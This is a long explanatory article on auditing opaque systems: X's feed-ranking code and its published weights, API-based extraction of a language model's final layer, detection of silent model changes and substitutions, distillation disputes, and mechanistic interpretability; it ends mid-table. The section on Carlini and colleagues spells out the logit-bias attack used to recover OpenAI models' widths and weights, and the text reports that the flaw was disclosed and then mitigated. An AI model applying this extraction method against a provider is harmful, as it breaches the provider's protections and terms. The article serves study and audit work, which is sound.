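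Random assignment makes this much better evidence about real users than test accounts can provide, but the intervals are wide. The political effects seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. About 85 per cent of participants reported keeping to their assigned feed most or all of the time. The experiment covered only active US users in 2023, and X could have changed the algorithm during those seven weeks without the researchers knowing.

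### Reading the code backwards

The experiment only turned the whole recommender on or off, so it could not show which part was responsible, but the code might. Twitter first published much of its recommender's code in March 2023, and Musk promised that anyone could then work out "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer (2026), computer scientists at the University of St. Gallen, audited the version that X published in September 2025. Such audits are still rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 studies of algorithms that found only one based on source code.

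The release has about 615,000 lines across dozens of services, too many to read from start to finish, so Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards. They listed the features that X had described as active or new, then started from the code that assembles the finished feed. They traced each decision back to whatever produced it, until they either found its origin in the release or reached something outside it. They used Anthropic's Claude models to find definitions and follow references, and verified every claim about the code themselves.

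At each step they checked reachability, meaning whether the system that serves the feed ever runs the code. X's 2025 release uses one main pipeline for the For You feed but still includes three older ones from 2023, whose files refer to 36 settings that no longer exist in the release. Without the check, X would have appeared to be withholding those settings. The older code also let verified users' posts reach strangers without the usual requirement that someone in the stranger's network had liked the post or followed its author. An auditor who thought this code was still in use would have accused X of a practice that the main pipeline in the release no longer contains.

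The treatment of paying users changed similarly. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, noted that the 2023 code could quadruple the score of a paying user's post for that user's followers and double it for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that these multipliers were gone by 2025. The paid badge is now an input to the ranking model, and it is unclear from the code whether it raises or lowers a post's score.

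They sorted the components into four classes by how much an outsider can learn about them:

| Class | What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that puts users' reputation scores on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X uses | The factor that lowers posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow: 0.75 by default, but X can override it |
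| Interface only | A request to an outside service and the form of its answer | The component that attaches labels from Grok, X's language model |
| Opaque | Only a name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into people's feeds |

### One reply on its way to a feed

Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the classes with a single post. It is a reply from a user with a paid blue badge, and the system evaluates it for a viewer who does not follow that user.

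1. A service gathers candidate posts from about 35 sources outside the viewer's network. Settings that X did not publish decide which sources run, and several sources depend on indexes that are also missing.
2. Filters drop the reply if it is more than 48 hours old, a duplicate, or something the viewer has already seen. These rules are fully inspectable.
3. The system adds information about the reply: its author's badge, a score for how well it fits the viewer's interests and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels. All of this comes from outside services.
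4. A ranking model called Navi, which is not in the release, predicts 15 probabilities, such as the chance that the viewer will like the reply. The system multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. By default it then multiplies the total by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 56 per cent of the original score.
5. If X has switched them on, four filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violent.
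6. The system combines the surviving posts with about twenty other elements, such as advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

An auditor can follow the reply through all six steps but can't calculate its score. The release omits the ranking model and sets all 30 weights to zero by default, which would give every post the same total.

### Thirteen gaps, and what Grok added

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where running code depends on something that X had not released. Four concern ranking: Navi, Phoenix (an alternative ranking model), the services that score how well a post fits a viewer's interests, and the data and settings behind reputation scores. Three concern Grok: the model and prompts that produce its labels, the definitions of those labels, and the codes for its topic categories. Four are lists or products that X maintains elsewhere: the evergreen posts, an index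 of evergreen videos, the source of the non-blue verification badges, and the whole system behind a row of videos in the feed. The last two are the real values of the 30 weights and the switches that determine which components run.

These gaps include the details that matter most to a critic of X. The release shows that the system predicts replies, likes and reports, but not which of these raise a post's ranking. Grok can also have a post removed as spam, and the release doesn't give the criteria it uses.

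The release that uses Grok reveals less about how X judges posts than the 2023 version did. In the 2023 version, ordinary classifiers made the safety decisions. X withheld their weights and training data, so the public could not check those decisions either, but it published the training code for one classifier and listed the eight kinds of abuse it was meant to detect. A researcher with access to such a classifier could have studied where it separated abuse from acceptable posts. Grok judges posts according to prompts that X withheld, and the release does not define "slop" or "low quality".

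The second problem, which would remain even if X published everything, is that a language model can give different answers to the same question. X stores one set of Grok's labels for each post and reuses it. An auditor who ran Grok again might get different labels and could not tell whether the stored ones were a fair reading of the post or a product of chance. Bekavac and Mayer therefore argue that auditors need the stored labels as well as the prompts.

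One label marks a post's political inclination as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses it only for statistics. The audit supports this for the released code, where no filter or ranking step uses the label. If X turns on a particular setting, the system logs how many posts of each kind it served to each viewer, but outsiders can't see what happens to those logs.

Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it published. They can download the release but cannot inspect X's servers, where settings can change at any time and differ between groups of users. Musk said changes came every 24 to 48 hours in 2023, but the repository received only two substantive updates between its first publication and the audit. CSMaP describes how Twitter removed code from the release that measured how often posts by particular groups of users appeared, after readers had noticed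 it. Only Twitter knew whether it had also stopped measuring. X could settle these doubts only by letting reviewers inspect the running system or by offering cryptographic proofs of the kind that now exist for some language models.

### The releases of 2026

X published a rewritten recommender in a new repository in January 2026, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. Musk promised to update the code every four weeks with notes for developers, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. In notes from May, X (2026) said it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and relied instead on Phoenix, now a model based on Grok. The May release included a small trained version of Phoenix and code for classifying posts. It also gave the formula for the final score, the sum of predicted probabilities, each multiplied by a weight, but not the weights.

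In July Musk went further and promised to publish X's entire code after a security review and to invite outsiders to check it against the running system, TechNews reported in *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Hutchinson noted in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026) that earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

The release of 13 August did contain the weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, lists them:

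| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send in a private message | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark as "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Suppose Phoenix predicts that a viewer will like a post with a probability of 5 per cent, reply with 0.4 per cent, copy its link with 0.1 per cent and report it with 0.002 per cent. Leaving out the other actions, the score is

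0.5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.004 + 20 × 0.001 − 234 × 0.00002 ≈ 0.060

If the viewer does not follow the author, the system multiplies this score by 0.75, which gives 0.045. It also lowers the scores of an author's second and later posts in the same feed, so that one account does not fill the feed.

This closes one of the 13 gaps, the missing weights, if X uses the published values, and it narrows others. Antipov reports that the August release also includes the code that trains and runs Phoenix, the filters that decide which posts strangers can see, and a long list of safety labels. Outsiders can try Phoenix with synthetic data and scaled-down settings, but this is no substitute for the full model that X trained on its users' behaviour. Some settings still depend on which experimental group a user belongs to.

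The weights only partly explain what the feed favours, because the formula applies them to probabilities that Phoenix has learned to predict. The formula treats a conservative activist and a newspaper alike, so if the feed still favours activists, as it did in 2023, the reason is probably that Phoenix predicts more responses to their posts. Checking that requires the trained model or another study of real feeds.

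X also started testing a tool called "Under the Hood", which lets selected users download a summary of the labels that limited the visibility of their posts in the past month. If many users pooled these files, researchers could compare them with the published filtering rules, though they would still be relying on X for both the files and the rules.

### Publishing the rules of the game

X published its code voluntarily. The EU's Digital Services Act, under which the European Commission fined X in December 2025, did not require it to. According to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, Keith Coleman, a vice-president of product at X, said in August that outsiders should be able to audit and criticise the ranking code, and that X wants a system people like, trust and find fair. Pensler reads the release as a response to growing criticism of misinformation and of the feed's hidden influence.

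The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* raised the concern, about the 2023 release, that people would use published rules to promote their own posts. Advice on how to do this appeared on the day of the August 2026 release, when Malk's *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* told readers that sharing a link was worth 40 likes and that a single report could destroy a post. Houghton's *X Opens Algorithm* (2026) advised musicians and marketers on video, chains of replies and links to other sites.

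Much of this advice misreads the formula. The weights apply to the predicted behaviour of one viewer, not to a count of what others have done, so dividing 234 by 0.5 does not show that one report cancels 468 likes. So many people repeated that claim that X added a clarification the next day. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to matter. According to Antipov, X also counts a report for ranking only if the post appeared in the reporter's home feed, so a group that opens a post from a shared link and reports it together should have little effect.

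To benefit from the large weight on copied links, a marketer would have to make Phoenix predict that real viewers will copy links to the marketer's posts. The marketer could write posts worth passing on, which X presumably wants, or run many accounts that copy links to one another's posts. Knowing the weight would help such a group decide where to put its effort. Disclosure is probably more dangerous for moderation than for ranking, because someone who knows exactly what triggers a spam label can stay just short of it. Bekavac and Mayer accept this as a legitimate reason for some secrecy, but point out that outsiders cannot tell which omissions it justifies.

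Secrecy would not stop people from gaming the feed, since anyone can see which posts spread. X could change the weights often so that published advice on gaming it goes out of date, but audits would go out of date too unless X published the changes.

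## Recovering part of a commercial language model through its public interface

X published its ranking formula but not the full trained model behind it. Companies that sell access to language models usually publish neither, but in 2023 several of their APIs returned numbers along with the text. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used those numbers to work out the weights in the last layer of two OpenAI models. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable.

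### Why logits reveal a model's width

By the time a prompt reaches the last layer, the earlier layers have reduced it to a list of d numbers, h. The last layer multiplies h by a table of weights, W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

z = Wh

The result, z, is the list of logits. The model's width, d, is much smaller than its vocabulary. LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta, has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its lists of 32,000 logits can vary in only 8,192 independent ways.

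Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four words:

| Word | Row of W | Logits, query 1, h = (1, 2) | Logits, query 2, h = (3, 1) | Logits, query 3, h = (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| no | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| maybe | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| later | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The third query's logits are twice the first's minus the second's (for "yes", 2 × 1 − 3 = −1). Every later query's logits will also be a weighted sum of the first two queries' logits, so an outsider who sees only the logits, not W or h, can conclude that d = 2.

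For large tables, investigators use a singular value decomposition, which splits a table into a sum of simple patterns and gives each a singular value that measures its size. The three singular values here are 8.0, 6.3 and 0, so two patterns make up the whole table. With real models, rounding errors leave small values instead of zeros, so investigators look for a sharp drop. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models, and for five of them the estimated width was within one of the true value. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

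The logits also contain a version of W. The outsider can use the first two queries as a substitute table, with the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). It produces the same logits as the real table if h changes to match. In general, for any invertible d × d table G,

Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h)

so the logits cannot show which version is the real one. Relations between words do survive. In both tables, the row for "maybe" is the sum of the rows for "yes" and "no". *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a refinement for models whose last normalisation step puts every h on a sphere. It narrows G down to a rotation or reflection, which leaves about half as many unknown numbers.

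### Getting the logits out of an API

No company returned whole lists of logits. OpenAI's API returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to keep the model from using a certain word. A large bias B lifts any token i into the top five, where the user can compare its log probability, y, with that of the token R that normally comes first:

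zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

In the first query above, "maybe" has the highest logit, 3. If the user adds 10 to the logit of "later", the API reports a log probability for "later" that is 7 higher than the one for "maybe". Subtracting the 10 gives −3, so the original logit of "later" is 3 lower than that of "maybe".

Each query can measure four tokens this way, so a full list for a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries. Recovering W requires such lists for more than d different prompts. Finding only the width takes fewer queries, because it requires only slightly more than d tokens per prompt.

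### What the researchers recovered, and how the companies responded

Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

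OpenAI had given permission in advance, which protected the team from terms of service that forbid reverse engineering. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the team not to publish two of them. The researchers recovered the whole last layer only for ada and babbage. With the best choice of G, the recovered weights differed from the real ones by about 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In the team's tests on open models, random weights differed by about 0.02.

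The last layer is a very small part of a model. In LLaMA-65B, it has 262 million of about 65 billion weights, or 0.4 per cent, and nobody could run the model with that layer alone. In a blog post also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team explains that the method relies on the last layer being a plain multiplication. Earlier layers also contain other kinds of steps, so the method probably cannot be extended to them.

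The team had known of the method since 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on real APIs. It warned the companies that December. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies restricted requests that combine a bias with log probabilities, which makes the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never let users set a bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

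Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, had independently found the same weakness. They estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width, which OpenAI had asked the other team to withhold. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Because errors can only make this measurement too high and widths are usually powers of two, they guessed 4,096. Known models of that width have around 7 billion weights, but the total could be much higher if gpt-3.5-turbo uses only some of its weights for each token.

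Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as an attack and proposed defences, while Finlayson and colleagues suggested that companies keep it as a feature because customers could use it to check what they were getting.

### Detecting silent changes

Finlayson and colleagues identified a model by the set of logit lists that its W can produce. This signature distinguished successive training versions of the same small model. If a provider's logits change but still fit the old signature, the provider has probably changed its hidden instructions or retrained only the earlier layers. If they no longer fit, it has changed the last layer or replaced the model.

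Collecting whole lists of logits is too expensive for daily monitoring. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) instead used a program that sends the letter "x", requests a single token in reply, and records the log probabilities that come with it. These vary a little even when the model stays the same, partly because other customers' requests affect the calculation, so the program compares averages over time. Checking GPT-4.1 every hour would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for a leading method that uses only text.

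The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each one model at one provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. The researchers contacted four providers about earlier suspicions. xAI and Fireworks did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

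Many APIs return no log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) monitors these with prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely output. Even a small change in the model tends to break the tie, which changes the text it returns. This method costs a thirtieth as much as existing ones. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin describes a change it detected in January 2026, when the provider Together AI began answering requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights from a different one with 14 billion. Together AI had announced the switch, but customers who missed the announcement kept requesting the smaller model and receiving the larger one.

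### Checking that the advertised model is the one answering

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, checked whether "shadow APIs" secretly substitute cheaper models for the ones they advertise. These services resell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the official companies do not offer it. The researchers found 17 of them in the code of 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three services by comparing the answers to set questions with those of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the answers did not match those of the advertised model. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

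The fingerprint performed well in tests where the researchers knew which model was running. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints in 3 per cent of tests and missed 5 per cent of substitutions, while a second method, which compares distributions of text, missed 19 per cent. The results from the real services are harder to interpret. In four of the 11 mismatches, the fingerprint matched a larger or newer relative of the advertised model, which a reseller cutting costs would be unlikely to choose. Although the fingerprint correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, the model answered only about 37 per cent of medical exam questions correctly there, against 84 per cent through Google's own API, and Zhang and colleagues could not establish why.

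Substitution is harder to detect when a provider replaces only some of its answers. The company TokenRhythm Technologies presents a method for this in *API-TAIL* (2026). The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model, so the method works only for models with public weights. The copy is used to score each answer:

z = (S − E) / σ

S is the answer's total surprise, the sum of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the copy assigns to each token. E is the expected total if the tokens were sampled from the copy, and σ is how much that total typically varies. If E is 20 and σ is 4, an answer with a surprise of 35 scores (35 − 20)/4 = 3.75. Honest providers may use different settings, such as how random the wording is, so the auditor first adjusts for any shift that all the answers share. An endpoint fails if too many of its answers still score above 3.

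An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents. These are some of the results when a provider replaced 10 per cent of its answers and the auditor sent requests like an ordinary user's:

| Advertised model | Substitute | Audits that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B, a cheaper relative | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, its predecessor, from another provider | 69% |
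| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% |

The false-alarm rate stayed below 7 per cent at each of 26 honest endpoints. In the last row, the audit detected an earlier version of the same model only 7 per cent of the time, even when that version supplied a quarter of the answers. This is a serious failure because an earlier version is an obvious substitute. These results also come from TokenRhythm's own test of its method.

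Providers can also save money by rounding a model's weights more coarsely. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the text of original models from that of rounded ones, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that some tests can detect rounding in some models. Log probabilities also help. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified the number format of a model's logits from only 20 log probabilities, and found that GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers and GPT-4o used 16-bit ones.

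Cai and colleagues see more promise in hardware, using a protected part of the processor that can certify which model is running. In their test it reduced tokens per second by less than 3 per cent under heavy load, far less overhead than today's cryptographic proofs add. But the provider has to install it, and customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Distillation and the dispute with Chinese laboratories

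Recovering the last layer gives an outsider some exact weights but none of the model's abilities. Distillation can transfer abilities without revealing any weights. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to another company's model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Text is enough for this, but scores make it more efficient because they include the probabilities of words the model did not choose.

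In their 2024 blog post, Carlini's team wrote that distilling a model was generally no cheaper than training one. By 2026, American companies regarded distillation as a serious threat. That February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that the Chinese company DeepSeek was distilling its models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In July, Anthropic called for tighter export controls, saying that unauthorised distillation was helping Chinese rivals catch up quickly (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

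The US government took up the accusation on 8 September, when the National Security Agency and other agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). Anthropic separately attributed campaigns to seven laboratories. On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

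The ministry is right that distillation is a common technique, but the American complaint is about distilling someone else's model without permission. Outsiders can't easily judge whether that happened, because the evidence is in the American companies' own account records. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures do not show how much Chinese AI as a whole owes to distillation. A count of exchanges shows how much material someone collected, but not how much it improved their model.

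*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes new safeguards that Anthropic introduced in October. One, called "preserved thinking", restricts users from editing a conversation's history, to make it harder to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic also strengthened the isolation between its models. As of mid-October, the government had not put the accused companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations, and had no comprehensive policy on distillation.

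Pressure for stronger measures continued in November. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) reported that distillation could undercut American limits on chip sales, since Chinese developers can build on their rivals' models. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and the government to use the Entity List. She argued that slowing Chinese competitors would give American companies more time to develop their models safely.

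### What the companies' defences cost auditors

The companies have a good case for limiting the number of queries. Recovering babbage's last layer took up to 40 million short queries, and Anthropic complained of 16 million exchanges. An *API-TAIL* audit takes 200 requests, and hourly checks of one endpoint take fewer than 9,000 a year. A limit could therefore obstruct large-scale copying without affecting most audits of this kind.

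The case for hiding scores is weaker, because people can distil a model from its text alone, while auditors lose their cheapest and most sensitive way to detect changes. In 2025 Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, returned log probabilities. That September, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token checks there.

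For models with public weights, hiding scores protects almost nothing, because anyone can download the model. Chauvin therefore asks providers to return scores at least for these models and for those no longer at the frontier. Companies have something to lose with secret models, but Finlayson and colleagues argue that a competitor who learns a model's width can neither reconstruct its last layer nor use that knowledge to improve a rival model. Restricting the combination of scores and biases already makes the last layer much more expensive to recover. Some companies seem to accept the remaining risk. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models still return the top 20 scores, even though these can reveal more than the user asked about.

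Other defences could mislead auditors as well as thieves. Carlini and colleagues propose, for example, adding random numbers to the last layer's input so that a model looks wider than it is. They made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024. Restrictions on editing conversations may also hinder researchers who want to test how a model continues from a particular starting point.

Companies could exempt registered auditors from such restrictions. This might work for studies of what a model can do, but it would undermine checks for model substitution because the provider would know who the auditors were. Zhang and colleagues did not contact the resellers during their audit because they feared this would change the results. If providers returned a few scores to every customer, auditors could get them without identifying themselves.

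## A small neural network fully reverse-engineered, and attempts on large ones

Carlini's team recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models but learned little about how those models arrive at their answers. Even someone who has all of a model's weights still has to work this out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to turn the weights into a procedure a person can follow and check. Their work requires white-box access, and its clearest successes are with very small networks that do arithmetic.

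### A network that adds on a dial

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a network that adds modulo 113. It adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more, much as ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock. The network is a one-layer transformer with over 200,000 weights, a much smaller version of the kind of network used in today's language models. An attention layer combines information about the two inputs, and a layer of 512 neurons processes the result. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, and it learned to answer nearly all the others, so it could not simply have memorised a table.

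The network treats each number as a position on a dial. It turns a number a into two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, or how many times the hand goes round the dial as a rises from 0 to 113. Plotted against a, both coordinates are waves. This network relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At each one it does the following:

1. It looks up the coordinates of a and b.
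2. It multiplies and combines them to find the position of the sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar formula for the sine. It never has to subtract 113, because a full turn leads back to the start.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and less for every other.

The logit of each answer is a weighted sum of its five scores, and the highest logit wins.

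The same method works for 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2. At frequency 1, each step on the dial is 360/7 = 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257 degrees and 4 is at 206. Together they make 463 degrees, or 103 after a full turn, which is the position of 2. The scores are:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
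| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 positions, the dial is much more crowded, so a single frequency gives a lead of only 0.0015. For example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but its scores at the five frequencies add up to only about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

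### Testing the explanation

Every correct way of adding gives the same sums, so correct answers are not evidence that the network uses this particular method. To test this, Nanda and colleagues changed parts of the network and measured the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. The loss is near 0 if the network gives the right answer a probability near 1, and about 4.7 if it gives all 113 possible answers equal probability.

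| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas, each built from waves of one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything from the logits except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of the five cosine scores | 0.00000005 |
| Remove the five frequencies from the output of the neuron layer | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. This is strong evidence for the explanation, which predicts which changes will damage the network and which will not. The explanation is incomplete, however, because the other 79 neurons did not fit the formulas as well and the cosine scores account for only 95 per cent of the variation in the logits.

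The network soon got its training sums right but did badly on new ones until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times, when an outside tester would have seen a sudden improvement. The researchers knew from their explanation which frequencies to look for, so they could see the method developing gradually from about the 1,400th pass.

### The same sums by another method

Zhong, a researcher at MIT, and three colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some of them used a different algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method above the Clock. A network whose attention layer gives both inputs the same fixed weight cannot use that layer to multiply, and it learned what they call the Pizza algorithm instead. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the dial and works out which slice of the disc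 the midpoint falls in. The scores then become

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and the factor is zero. The same is true of 2 and 8, so at this frequency the network cannot distinguish 1 + 7 = 8 from 2 + 8 = 10. It compensates by using several frequencies, since numbers that are opposite at one are usually not opposite at another. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one frequency at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in this network's logits, and the Clock formula 75 per cent.

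Two networks can therefore pass the same test while working differently inside, so an auditor who has explained one version of a model has to recheck the explanation on the next. How different the methods are depends partly on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that Zhong's team relied only on trying every input to confirm what the Pizza network's neuron layer computes, which left open how the layer computes it.

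An algorithm can also look disordered because the investigator is using the wrong mathematics. Earlier researchers found no simple pattern in networks that multiply modulo a prime because, according to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they looked for waves suited to addition. The right waves appear once each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁹. Since 3⁶ is 1, this equals 3³, or 6, which is 5 × 4 modulo 7. The network the paper studied multiplies by adding these exponents, which wrap around like the hours on a clock.

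### Why a neuron has several meanings

Language models are harder to reverse-engineer because they have far more neurons and no single task to guide the investigator. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda written jointly by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, divides reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Nanda's team carried out all three steps by hand for one small network. For large models, every step is still an open problem, as is using the results to monitor and control AI systems.

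Neurons seem the obvious parts to start with, but most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of them. Four neurons can represent six concepts if each concept activates a different pair:

| Concept | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| Cat | 1 and 2 |
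| Chair | 1 and 3 |
| Bread | 1 and 4 |
| Rain | 2 and 3 |
| Law | 2 and 4 |
| Song | 3 and 4 |

Neuron 1 now responds to cats, chairs and bread, so its activity alone doesn't show which of them the text is about. The code works only while few concepts are active at once. If all four neurons are active, the text could be about a cat and a song, a chair and the law, or bread and rain. With 1,000 neurons, pairs could represent almost half a million concepts, again only if few are active at once.

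Researchers call such a combination a feature, and from 2023 they used sparse autoencoders to look for features automatically. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites a list of activations, x, as a much longer list, f, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

f = max(0, Ex + b), x̂ = Df

Training adjusts the tables E and D and the constants b to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

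The left-hand term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The right-hand term penalises large numbers in f, so most of them end up at zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Given the activations 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 0, a good autoencoder for the example above would output 0.9 for "cat" and zero for everything else. Researchers label each feature themselves, after looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

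The early results caused great excitement, which had largely faded by 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a guide to the field from September 2026, explains that different teams got different features from the same model and that the features' labels were too neat. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any text with a vaguely religious tone, or to text with no obvious connection to religion. When researchers used features for practical work such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally worked as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists further problems, including features that never become active, concepts that split across several features, and sparse autoencoders that can find different features when retrained from a new random start. Two auditors could therefore describe the same model in different terms, with no obvious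 way to tell which is right.

### Tracing a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Features are only the parts, and an explanation also has to say how they work together. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits, or groups of connected features that produce a particular behaviour, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. They worked in four steps:

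1. They trained a substitute for the model's neuron layers, with 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time.
2. They ran the substitute on one prompt, copied the original model's attention patterns, and added corrections wherever the substitute's activations were wrong.
3. They drew a graph of how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer, dropped the weak connections, and grouped similar features by hand.
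4. They changed the corresponding activations in the original model to see whether it responded as the graph predicted.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first have identified the state. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. These combine with features for saying the name of a capital and make "Austin" the most likely answer. A more direct path from Dallas to Austin also contributes. The researchers then intervened:

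| Change to the activations | Model's answer |
|---|---|
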